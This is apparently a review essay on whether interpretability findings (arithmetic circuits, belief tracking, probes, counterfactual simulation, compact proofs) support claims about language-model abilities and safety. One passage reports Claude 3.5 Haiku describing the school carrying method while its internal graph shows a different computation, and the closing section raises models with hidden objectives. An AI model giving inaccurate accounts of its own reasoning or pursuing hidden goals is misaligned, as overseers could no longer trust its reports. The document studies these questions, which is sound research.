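| Reasoning about time | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.094 | 0.243 |

On GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the weights for quantitative reasoning only tied for sixth in impact among the ten sets. On LogiQA, the weights for deductive reasoning ranked fifth. Kim and colleagues conclude that every benchmark draws on a mixture of abilities and that labels such as "math" and "logic" describe this mixture poorly.

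### Do the weights belong to one ability?

That conclusion holds only if each ablation removes the ability it is named after. Ten volunteers checked a sample of the questions and chose the intended ability 92.2 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the questions are labelled correctly, but it does not show what the weights do. A weight might score highly on the quantitative questions because it helps the model read English or choose between four options.

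Kim and colleagues don't report two obvious checks. One is to give all ten sets of questions to each ablated model and see whether it does worst on the set used to choose which weights to zero. The other is to zero the same number of weights at random. Han's group, by contrast, measured the damage on other tasks in the same domain and on tasks in different domains, which makes their double dissociation more convincing.

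Judging by the published scores, the lesions also don't seem very specific. The "quantitative" lesion affected factual questions slightly more than GSM8K, and programming nearly four times as much as GSM8K. On MBPP, a second programming benchmark, all ten lesions had impacts between 0.092 and 0.132. The researchers think this is because programming requires many skills, but general damage to the model would produce the same pattern.

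One ablated model's answer to a word problem shows how hard it is to identify what an ablation has removed. The question was how long someone walks in five eight-hour working days if she walks for five minutes every hour. The intact model gave the correct answer, 200 minutes. The ablated model converted each day into 480 minutes, multiplied by five as though she walked for five minutes in every minute, and arrived at 12,000 minutes. Its multiplication was correct, and the error was in how it interpreted the problem.

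Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. A separate comparison in the paper gives GSM8K accuracy as 77.3 per cent before the quantitative ablation and 74.2 per cent after it, which is an impact of 0.040, not the reported 0.060. The same calculation for NQ-Open gives 0.24, not the reported 0.07. The paper also claims that some ablations raised LogiQA accuracy by one to two percentage points, but an impact of −0.010 on a test with four options can't amount to more than about 0.75 points.

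The three models' profiles had an average similarity of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the researchers take as broad agreement. But by their formula, a profile split 80 to 20 between two abilities has a similarity of 0.72 to one split 20 to 80, so 0.64 is weak evidence that the models use the same mixture of abilities.

GSM8K still very plausibly tests more than arithmetic, since a model has to understand the story before calculating. Evaluators could investigate this without ablation by keeping the story and making the numbers harder, or by keeping the calculation and simplifying the story. *Benchmark Profiling* gives them a reason to run these tests, but it doesn't yet establish which abilities a benchmark measures.

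### Addition by many small rules

Arithmetic is easier to study because evaluators know every right answer and, for small numbers, can test every problem. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave three models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2 per cent, and Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters got 98.0 per cent. Models could get these scores by adding digits and carrying, as taught in school, or by memorising a large table of sums.

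Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that models do arithmetic neither by following a general algorithm nor by memorising answers. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models, mainly the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. Using activation patching, they found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to keep faithfulness high.

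Many of these neurons follow simple rules. For 226 − 68, for instance, one neuron activates because the answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when a number in the problem is even or falls within a certain range. The researchers call each rule a heuristic and the whole method a "bag of heuristics".

Rules like these can together produce an exact answer even though each is vague. Suppose a model is calculating 226 − 68. One group of neurons favours answers from 150 to 180, a second favours answers from 140 to 165, and a third favours answers that end in 8. The only answer all three groups favour is 158, which is correct.

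The researchers matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. This figure depends on their own list of types and on a threshold of 60 per cent overlap between the problems that activate a neuron and those the heuristic covers. Their ablations are better evidence. When they removed one type of heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 per cent, and accuracy on other problems fell less. They could also predict from the numbers in a problem which neurons the model needed to solve it. Removing those neurons reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose heuristics didn't apply.

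The account explains individual mistakes less well. The researchers expected that too few heuristics would apply to the problems the model got wrong, but more applied to these than to the ones it got right. The heuristics did give slightly less total support to the correct answer when the model failed.

### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a more orderly method. They found that models represent a number by its position on a line and on several circles, a shape they call a generalised helix. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, so the position on the circle of 10, for example, gives the last digit. The representation of a number *a* is a weighted combination of

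*a*, cos(2π*a* ÷ *T*) and sin(2π*a* ÷ *T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

To add two numbers, the model can rotate around every circle at once, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition. With 36 and 59, the positions are:

| Circle | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

Goodfire, which studies the internals of AI models, describes an addition module that likewise solves a separate small sum for each circle and combines the results.

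In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers' representations to the final position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a representation of the sum, and feed-forward layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activity with values calculated from the helix formula for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the model's actual activity for the right number and 3.09 when they used a polynomial formula with as many terms. A helix fitted to numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

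However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find out how the feed-forward layers do the addition itself, which is calculating the representation of the sum from those of the two numbers. They suspect that the layers use trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate this step.

They also examined GPT-J's mistakes. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 per cent were 10 too low and 27.9 per cent were 10 too high. A pupil who forgets to carry also gets answers that are 10 too low, but only when the last digits add up to 10 or more. GPT-J's answers were no more likely to be 10 too low in such sums, which is evidence against a failure to carry. The researchers found that its logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the right answer also get high scores.

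### A textbook explanation for a different method

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the model added 36 and 59 through two parallel paths. One produced a rough total of 92, while the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together these gave 95.

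When the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method is correct, but it isn't the one in the graph. The model was presumably trained on many explanations of addition and learned to produce one separately from learning to add. Anthropic presents such work as a response to the limits of what people can learn by talking to a model.

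The mismatch applies to a sum the model answered immediately. If a model writes out each digit and carry before it answers, those steps become part of its input and may well influence the result. The finding is therefore a reason to doubt explanations given afterwards, but it doesn't show that written working is always irrelevant.

### How far the three accounts conflict

In all three accounts, the model narrows down the answer in several ways at once, rather than using a complete table of sums or the method taught in school. The paths in Claude resemble parts of the helix, since the circle of 10 gives the last digit, while the line and the circle of 100 give the approximate size. If the rough total is 92 and the last digit is 5, the nearest candidate is 95. A neuron that favours answers ending in 5 would be a heuristic in one account and part of how the model uses the circle of 10 in another.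 Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such periodic features, but consider them only part of the method.

The two accounts disagree about how the computation is organised. In the rotation account, the model builds one representation of the sum and then reads the answer from it. In the heuristics account, many neurons each add support for different answers, and no single procedure coordinates them. Both might be right about different models. Kantamneni and Tegmark did their detailed work on GPT-J, and found that the helix for the sum explained less in Llama 3.1. They think Llama probably uses modified algorithms, partly because the neurons that Nikankin's group found in a closely related model look different from those in GPT-J.

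The studies also cover different problems. GPT-J seems to represent numbers from 100 upwards differently from smaller ones, so the rotation account may not extend to 226 − 68. The account also works less well for some other operations, such as multiplying by 1.5, where the helix recovered less of the effect than a general-purpose summary of the activity with the same number of dimensions. Nobody has shown that one method covers all four operations in all these models.

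As with the Clock and the Pizza, part of the dispute is about what counts as one algorithm. The dispute has little effect on the claim that Llama 3.1 can add two numbers below 100, because the researchers tested every such sum with the same form of question. It matters more for longer numbers, because the school method works for any length but these studies covered only numbers that fit in a single token. An evaluator interested in longer sums can test them directly, and should also test whether the model does better when it writes out its working.

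Small models built only for addition provide a clearer example of internal analysis finding a weakness. Quirke and Barez (*Understanding Addition in Transformers*, 2023) analysed a one-layer model that processes the digits in parallel. They identified and explained a rare kind of sum on which the model did badly.

Random tests can miss such cases. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) notes that there are ten billion ways to add two five-digit numbers. The rarest difficult case, in which a carry passes through every digit (as in 55555 + 44445), occurs in only 0.002 per cent of sums. A random test of 1,000 sums therefore has about a 2 per cent chance of including one, and an evaluator would need about 150,000 sums for a 95 per cent chance. Anyone who knows the school method could think of this case and test it directly, but evaluators may not know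 the difficult cases for tasks that people understand less well than addition.

### Beliefs in stories

Tests of whether models understand other people's beliefs have often given fragile results. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on variations of a standard story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Someone who can't see inside the bag should believe it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still gave that answer, although the person could now see the popcorn. Success on the standard story was therefore poor evidence that the model was tracking what the person knew.

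In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for a mechanism in a later model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. In their stories, two characters each fill a container and may not know what the other has done. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model then has to say what Bob believes is in the bottle.

The researchers found that the model marks each character, container and drink by its order in the story. At the word "beer", it stores the markers for Bob and the bottle. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model finds the drink with matching markers, then retrieves the word. The researchers call each of these retrievals a lookback. If the story says that Bob can see Carla, the model uses another marker to retrieve what she did and adds it to what Bob knows.

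They tested these steps with interchange interventions, copying the markers from one story into another and checking whether the answer changed as their account predicted. The results are much stronger evidence that the model combines information about who did what and who saw it than a correct answer alone would be. The results also make it unlikely that the model handled these stories by just repeating the answer to a famous test.

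This is compatible with Ullman's result, because he tested an earlier model and because a model may have a mechanism for tracking beliefs that some stories don't engage. Ullman's transparent-bag story also requires knowledge about materials and labels, whereas Prakash's stories specify whether one character can see the other. The mechanism is evidence that the model can track beliefs in a family of simple stories, but only more varied tests can show how far the ability extends.

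Whether the mechanism tracks *beliefs* is also debatable. If neither character sees the other, the model can answer by finding what Bob put in the bottle, without any concept of a mind. The stories about what Bob can see are better evidence, because the model has to use that information to decide what to attribute to him. Whether this is enough depends on whether belief-tracking is just reliable bookkeeping of this kind or requires a richer understanding of people. Learning more about the markers is unlikely to settle that disagreement.

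### Rules that apply to any words

Raven's Progressive Matrices are a common test of abstract reasoning in people. Each problem is a grid of figures with one missing, and the test-taker must infer the rules that connect the rest. Shah and colleagues discuss a text version in which Webb and others replaced the shape, size and colour of each figure with digits. Language models did about as well on it as people.

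Similar overall scores don't show that models and people solve the problems in the same way. Shah and colleagues recommend also comparing how their errors change as the problems become more complex.

Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied simpler problems. Suppose that a model reads "dax wug dax" and "pim lor pim", then has to continue "tef nol". The rule is that the third word repeats the first, so the answer is "tef". The researchers describe three groups of attention heads:

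- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, represent each word by its role in the pattern, such as A or B, based on how the words relate to each other.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, use the earlier examples to predict which role comes next.
- Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the word that has this role in the current example.

Because the words are arbitrary, a model is unlikely to be recalling the answer. But it might still solve the example above by copying the word two places back, without representing roles. Yang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the heads carry information about the role separately from the word, and found evidence that they do.

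Their results weaken the claim that language models can only match familiar surface patterns, at least for rules of this kind. They are much weaker evidence about Raven's matrices, which can combine several rules. A model that represents the roles A and B might still fail to find the right combination. Showing that a model uses this mechanism on the digit matrices would require intervening on the model while it solves them.

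### Where a better behavioural test would have been enough

Some of these findings have behavioural counterparts, and others don't.

| Finding | What a behavioural test could show |
|---|---|
| GSM8K may depend on more than arithmetic | Whether accuracy changes more with harder stories or harder numbers |
| GPT-J's errors of 10 don't seem to come from forgotten carries | The same thing, from a list of its wrong answers |
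| Claude's explanation of its addition doesn't match the method it used | Very little, because its explanation is correct arithmetic |
| Llama 3 uses information about what a character can see | Whether its answers depend on that information in new stories |
| Llama 3 marks characters and objects by their order | Perhaps an unusual weakness when the order is confusing, but not the markers |
| Models represent words by their role in a rule | Whether the rule works with new words and different spacing, but not how |

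The behavioural tests in the right-hand column can provide most of the evidence needed for a claim about ability, because they show whether success continues when the story, the words or the numbers change. The internal analyses added the most where the claim was about a process, such as whether Claude used the method it described. More questions about addition might have made a careful evaluator suspicious, but they could not have shown that Claude was using two parallel paths.

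Knowing a mechanism can also suggest new behavioural tests, as with CLIP and the labelled apple. If a model identifies characters by their order, an evaluator might write stories in which one character acts twice or two characters act at once. If the model passes these tests, the original account of the mechanism may be incomplete.

### Unhuman mechanisms and real abilities

A model may be able to add even if it doesn't use the method people learn at school. Da Pelo and colleagues give the example of an aeroplane, which flies by mechanisms quite different from a bird's. Studying an aeroplane therefore wouldn't tell us how birds fly. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for the mistake of explaining a machine's performance by a theory of how people do the same task, just because the results match.

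The mechanisms for addition partly resemble human ones. Many people estimate 36 + 59 as a bit under 100, notice that it has to end in 5, and answer 95. If their answers are reliable, we would say they can add. On Harding and Sharadin's account of capability, a model that uses a bag of heuristics to get the right answer across the whole range can also add.

The mechanism counts against claims that the system works like a person. Da Pelo and colleagues think such claims require the system to resemble a person in structure as well as performance, though not exactly, since a complete model of a person would be another person. How much similarity is enough depends on what the model is meant to explain. A language model that gets correct totals without carrying is adequate for an accountant, but not for a psychologist using it to study how children learn to carry.

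An unusual mechanism can matter to an accountant using the system because it affects which mistakes the system makes. People often check a sum quickly by looking at the last digit, which catches many human mistakes. GPT-J's most common numerical errors were exactly 10 too high or too low, so the last digit was right and this check would have missed them.

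## Whether mechanisms predict behaviour beyond the test

If knowing a model's mechanism adds anything to its test results, it should help people predict how the model will behave on untested inputs. Prediction is therefore a fair way to compare mechanistic and behavioural evidence. Researchers can score forecasts based on either kind of evidence against what the model then does, without first agreeing on what reasoning is or when an explanation is complete.

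A fair test compares predictions based on mechanistic evidence with those of a good behavioural predictor, since beating chance shows little. The new inputs also have to differ from the familiar ones, because past behaviour is already a good guide to behaviour on similar inputs. Mechanistic evidence that doesn't improve predictions might still help developers repair a model, but it would be hard to argue that a claim about ability requires it.

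### Two ways to score a forecast

In an invented example, a forecaster estimates the probability that each of a model's five answers is correct. The forecasts are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for the three answers that turn out to be right, and 0.6 and 0.2 for the two that turn out to be wrong.

AUC-ROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the forecaster ranks the answers. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen wrong one. The example has six such pairs, and the forecaster ranks five of them correctly, so the AUC-ROC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

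The Brier score measures how close the forecasts are to the outcomes:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

Lower is better. The forecaster in the example scores 0.17, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

If the forecaster halves every probability, the ranking and the AUC-ROC stay the same, but the Brier score rises to 0.29. A method can therefore separate right answers from wrong ones well and still give misleading probabilities.

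### Checking new inputs for a known mechanism

The most direct evidence that mechanisms help with prediction comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict which answers of Llama 3, in its version with eight billion parameters, would be correct on five tasks:

- Indirect object identification, the task about Mary and John.
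- PriceTag, in which it says whether a price lies between two limits.
- RAVEL, in which it names the country a city belongs to.
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.
- UnlearnHP, in which an instruction tells the model to pretend that it knows nothing about *Harry Potter*, and the researchers check whether it keeps to this.

The researchers then changed the inputs in ways that kept each task the same but made the model less accurate. For instance, they replaced English names with those of Chinese poets, or labelled the options in MMLU "Alfa" and "Bravo" instead of A and B. They call these inputs out-of-distribution because they differ from the ones used to find the mechanism, though Llama may well have seen similar text in training.

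Both of their methods begin with an algorithm that earlier research had proposed for the task. In the algorithm proposed for indirect object identification, the model stores whether the correct name came first or second and uses that position to retrieve the name. The researchers searched the residual stream for directions that hold this variable, using familiar sentences that the model had completed correctly. They judged the result by its interchange-intervention accuracy, which is how often a swap changed the answer as the algorithm predicts.

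The first method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model uses the same variable on a new input:

1. Run the model on the new sentence, and record its answer and the activity along the chosen directions.
2. Run it on a familiar sentence, with that activity copied in.
3. Check whether the answer matches the algorithm. If the model chose the first name in the new sentence, it should now choose the first name in the familiar one.
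4. Repeat this with other familiar sentences. The share of matches is the score.

A high score suggests that the model reached its new answer the same way it had reached correct answers before. This isn't conclusive, because a model that stored the wrong position and then used it normally would also score highly.

The second method, value probing, takes less computation. The researchers train a simple classifier to read the variable's value from the same directions. The classifier might give "first" a probability of 0.98 on one new sentence, and on another give 0.55 to "first" and 0.45 to "second". The higher of the two probabilities is the score, so the method would predict that a mistake is more likely on the second sentence.

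Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two kinds of baseline. The first, a confidence score, is the probability the model gave to the tokens it produced. The second, a correctness probe, is a classifier trained on the model's internal activity for right and wrong answers. That activity came from a location not chosen by causal tests, such as the last token of the prompt. In each test, half of the answers were right.

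### What the mechanism added

On familiar inputs, knowing the mechanism made little difference. Counterfactual simulation reached an AUC-ROC of 0.999 on indirect object identification, compared with 0.935 for the confidence score. On PriceTag and UnlearnHP, the ordinary probe did slightly better than counterfactual simulation, as did the confidence score on MMLU.

The changed inputs produced larger differences. The table gives AUC-ROC for the confidence score that did best on average and for the version of counterfactual simulation that compares the meaning of the answers.

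| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence score | Probe on last token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, other currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| PriceTag, typing errors | 96% → 80% | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.875 |
| Indirect object, Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Indirect object, reworded | 98% → 71% | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.805 | 0.815 |
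| RAVEL, other language | 90% → 86% | 0.874 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL, other examples | 90% → 78% | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, other option labels | 65% → 60% | 0.707 | 0.784 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| MMLU, distracting option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.626 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |
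| Average | | 0.723 | 0.714 | 0.745 | 0.862 |

Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 13.84 per cent for counterfactual simulation. This is a gain of about 14 percentage points, from 0.723 to 0.862, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

The advantage also remained when the model's accuracy fell. In one version of RAVEL, the prompt begins with two worked examples about cities in the same country. When that country was Vietnam, the model was 89 per cent accurate, and the AUC-ROC was 0.903 for the confidence score and 0.932 for counterfactual simulation. When it was Suriname, accuracy was 72 per cent and the confidence score's AUC-ROC fell to 0.693, while counterfactual simulation's was almost unchanged at 0.931. Supporters of mechanistic evidence hope for results like this, since people most need a warning when a model is making more mistakes.

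However, the average gain depends on the baseline used for comparison, and no single baseline was best on all ten tests. Another version of the confidence score, which uses only the tokens that state the answer, reached 0.931 on the longer *Harry Potter* passages and beat counterfactual simulation there. Choosing the best baseline for each test would raise the baseline average to about 0.80 and shrink the gain to about 6 points. An evaluator could not know the best baseline in advance, so 6 points understates the practical benefit, but simple methods often came close.

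Value probing averaged only 2 points more than the confidence score, and it was clearly worse on RAVEL. So most of the gain came from repeatedly copying activity into other runs, which takes many extra runs of the model for each answer. An evaluator could use the same computing power to ask the question in several wordings and check whether the answers agree. Huang and colleagues didn't test a behavioural method like this, which might have done better than the confidence score.

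The method also depends on knowing what mechanism to look for. Researchers had worked out the algorithms for indirect object identification and PriceTag in some detail, but understood only part of the mechanism for the other three tasks. On MMLU, for example, Huang and colleagues could check how the model picks an option, but not how it works out the law or algebra. Counterfactual simulation performed better on one of the two MMLU tests and worse on the other, and its results on UnlearnHP were split the same way. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that even partial knowledge is useful. The mixed results are also a reason to expect smaller gains on open-ended work, where researchers usually know even less about the mechanism.

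Nearly all the results come from one model. The researchers repeated the RAVEL experiment on two others, with 8 and 13 billion parameters, but tested only familiar inputs. They left out a 70-billion-parameter model because counterfactual simulation took too much computing power.

Counterfactual simulation flags doubtful answers after the model has given them. A hospital could use these flags to decide which letters a doctor should check again. But the method would not have predicted that rewording the indirect-object task would cut accuracy from 98 to 71 per cent. Wang and colleagues did make that kind of prediction, that repeating both names would cause GPT-2 small to make mistakes.

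### A probe that failed on new questions

*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding*, a position paper that calls the demand for mechanisms a double standard, describes a pilot with the opposite result. The pilot tested Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, on questions from TruthfulQA and SimpleQA. On out-of-distribution questions, a linear probe on the residual stream had a Brier score of 0.501, while predictions from features of the model's behaviour scored 0.104 (lower is better).

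A Brier score near 0.5 could mean that the probe gave every case a probability of 0 or 100 per cent and was wrong about half of them. Some researchers use a version that sums the errors for both possible outcomes, which gives a constant forecast of 50 per cent a score of 0.5. Either way, the probe did no better than chance on the new questions, which matches the paper's description.

The behavioural Brier score of 0.104 is harder to judge, because Brier scores depend on how varied the outcomes were. If a model answers 10 per cent of a set of hard questions correctly, someone who gives every answer a 10 per cent chance of being right gets a Brier score of 0.09 without being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. This would be clear from the AUC-ROC, which is 0.5 for a constant forecast. A low Brier score is therefore impressive only if it is lower than the score for always forecasting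 the average.

Separating probes from causally tested variables removes much of the conflict with Huang's results. The Gemma probe is similar to one of Huang's baselines, and those baselines also did badly on new inputs. On PriceTag, the last-token probe's score fell from 0.955 to 0.627 when the currency changed. On the reworded indirect-object task it scored 0.444, which is worse than guessing. Both studies suggest that a probe can learn a cue that goes with correct answers on familiar inputs but not on new ones. Neither result counts against mechanistic evidence in the strict sense, because nobody had shown by intervention that the models used what these probes detected.

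Behavioural features held up well in the Gemma pilot, but confidence scores became much less reliable in several of Huang's tests. The studies used different tasks, models and scores, so we can't tell whether Huang's method would have outperformed the behavioural features on Gemma.

The position paper proposes to settle such questions with a shared contest, the Predictive Understanding Benchmark, open to any method, whether it examines a model's internals or only its behaviour. Researchers would use each method to make forecasts in four settings of increasing difficulty, the hardest of which would test whether the method still works on a different model. The benchmark would score forecasts with proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, under which forecasters do best on average by stating the probabilities they believe.

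This design is sensible. The ranking of methods changed between settings in the pilot, which is a good reason to use several. However, the test on a different model would favour behavioural methods, because researchers have to locate a mechanism again in each new model. A method that fails this test may still predict the behaviour of the model it was built for, and that may be the only model the evaluator cares about.

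The paper also makes a prediction from a general theory rather than from a circuit. If brains and language models share principles of computation, then limiting how much a model can write before it answers should impair it as mental overload impairs people. In four families of models, the limit impaired tasks that require combining several steps but not pattern matching. The prediction was correct, but people who reject the theory might have made it too, because a model with no room to write out intermediate steps has to answer without them.

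### Reading activations without intervening

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran a larger contest on behaviour they had not planted or chosen in advance. They collected odd responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the formula gives 2 to 11. Gemma made this error in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", so the original names had apparently caused the mistake.

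Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that describe the activity inside the model under study: a sparse autoencoder and two language models trained to describe activations or answer questions about them. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The researchers got the same result with a second model under study and with forecasters from OpenAI and Google.

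The forecaster did use the tools' output. In the randomNum case, one tool's output described Gemma as probably generating a number "between min and max", which pointed towards the cause. But in other cases the output missed the cause or suggested a wrong one. It usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the forecaster could already see, but almost never how the two were connected. For edits that did change the behaviour, one tool's output included the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

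This is strong evidence against relying on such tools for ordinary predictions, but it isn't a test of mechanistic evidence in the strict sense. Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching and every other kind of intervention, which would have ruled out counterfactual simulation too. They did so because a forecaster that can intervene could come close to running the experiment it is supposed to predict.

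Their contest also suited behavioural methods, because anyone who could run the model could find the right answer by editing the prompt. In a comment on a forum post about the study, one of the researchers says the result lowered their opinion of the tools, but expects the tools to be most useful where behavioural experiments are difficult or impossible. That is plausible, though in those cases nobody can easily check whether a tool is right.

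The researchers also used the records of these experiments to train models to say whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The trained models improved substantially, even on a kind of test not included in their training, where a hint in the prompt suggests an answer. This improvement came from behavioural data, without any circuit analysis.

### A pattern that predicts a rule without carrying it out

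It would be convenient if causally tested variables always predicted behaviour and mere correlations never did. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found a case that doesn't fit. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets, using only strings on which two rules agree:

| String | Equal numbers of "(" and ")" | Every bracket properly closed | Where it appeared |
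|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Yes | Yes | Training |
| (() | No | No | Training |
| )( | Yes | No | New test only |

A model can classify the training strings perfectly either by counting brackets or by checking that they are properly nested. All 270 models were at least 99 per cent accurate on familiar strings, so those scores could not show which rule a model would follow on strings where the two rules give different answers. On such strings, most models followed one of the two rules. A few instead looked only at the first bracket, although they didn't do this on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that this habit was left over from early in training, and that the models had learned to suppress it only on the kind of string they were trained on.

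The researchers then found that, on familiar strings, some models had an attention head that gave consistently different weights to positions where more brackets had closed than opened, which is what someone checking the nesting would look for. Models with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings. The number of layers also helped predict which rule a model followed, since models with one layer never learned to check nesting. But the attention patterns improved the prediction beyond what the design and training settings could provide.

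To test whether these heads carried out the rule, Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly. Models where a head reliably picked out the misplaced brackets then followed the nesting rule less well, as expected. But most of the heads attended to misplaced brackets in some strings and to the other brackets in the rest. Models with these heads followed the rule *better* after the change, so the heads had been hindering the rule even though their attention pattern correctly predicted that the models would follow it.

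Testing the ablations only on familiar strings would also have been misleading. They lowered accuracy on those strings by an average of just 0.6 percentage points, and a model's drop in accuracy there correlated only weakly (0.24) with the ablation's effect on new strings. Safety researchers could make a similar mistake if they ablate a component, see no change on their test set, and conclude that the component doesn't matter.

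Li and colleagues therefore propose to judge an interpretation by whether it predicts behaviour on new inputs, even if it doesn't describe the causes. A doctor can likewise use a symptom to diagnose a disease without supposing that the symptom causes it. The weakness of such evidence is that it depends on having many models to compare. The researchers could trust their pattern because they had trained hundreds of models and seen how each behaved. An evaluator usually has one large model, with no list of the rules it might be following and no comparable models to show what a pattern tends to mean. In the bracket experiment, an evaluator could also have tested the models directly on the string ")(".

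### Proofs that cover every input

Understanding a model's mechanism might also support a guarantee about its accuracy. If the possible inputs are limited, an evaluator can prove how accurate a model is by running all of them. A model that picks the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63 has 16,777,216 possible inputs, which a computer can manage, but each further number multiplies the total by 64. The evaluator may not need to run them all if the model's weights show that one head always attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, because a proof based on that mechanism can cover millions of inputs at once.

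In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and others proved guaranteed minimum accuracies for small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. They wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and applied them to models from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a guarantee closer to the model's real accuracy.

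These proofs go further than any forecast because they hold even for inputs that nobody has run. They also test an explanation unusually strictly, since a wrong one won't yield a good guarantee. But they apply only where someone can define every input and its correct answer, which is possible for lists of numbers but not for conversations. Even the small models contained many minor irregularities that no explanation covered. A proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way, so the guarantee weakens as they accumulate, and a large model has far more of them.

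### Three standards for a claim about mechanism

Lee and colleagues set out three standards for claims about mechanisms. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that a specific test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, meaning that repeated analyses find the same mechanism and small changes to the input don't overturn it. And it should be predictive, meaning that researchers can use it to predict what the model will do in new conditions.

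Researchers can find a neuron that affects a model's output, and get the same result on similar texts, without knowing what the neuron responds to. Suppose a model translates into Spanish, where the word for "the" depends on gender, and in the available texts all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. Researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form, and it activates for every doctor. It may be responding to the profession, which would be a bias, or to the fact that the person is a man, which would not. Repeating the experiment on similar texts will give the same result either way. The two explanations predict different results for a doctor who is a woman, so researchers need to test a case like that before they can decide whether to change the model.

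Lee and colleagues judge four common families of methods by these standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model first estimates expert-chosen concepts, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray, and then bases its answer on those estimates. Doctors can correct an estimate and see the answer change, but the approach works only for concepts chosen in advance.

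None of the four families meets all three standards. The ratings are the authors' judgements, and some are debatable. Attention patterns get a "no" for prediction, yet they predicted which rule Li's models would follow. The table also leaves out the approach that has predicted best so far, which is to locate a variable by intervention and then look for it in new inputs. Huang's version is falsifiable, because the swaps could have failed to change the answers, and it was predictive on most of the changed inputs. Its reproducibility is less clear. The results were stable across three random samples of the data, but nobody has shown that the advantage on changed inputs carries over to another model.

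## Mechanistic evidence for claims about safety

Huang and colleagues could check their forecasts because they knew which answers were right and which variable to look for. Evaluators who want to show that a model is safe often know neither. For example, they may want to establish that the model has no hidden objective without knowing what such an objective would make it do or where in the network to look for one.

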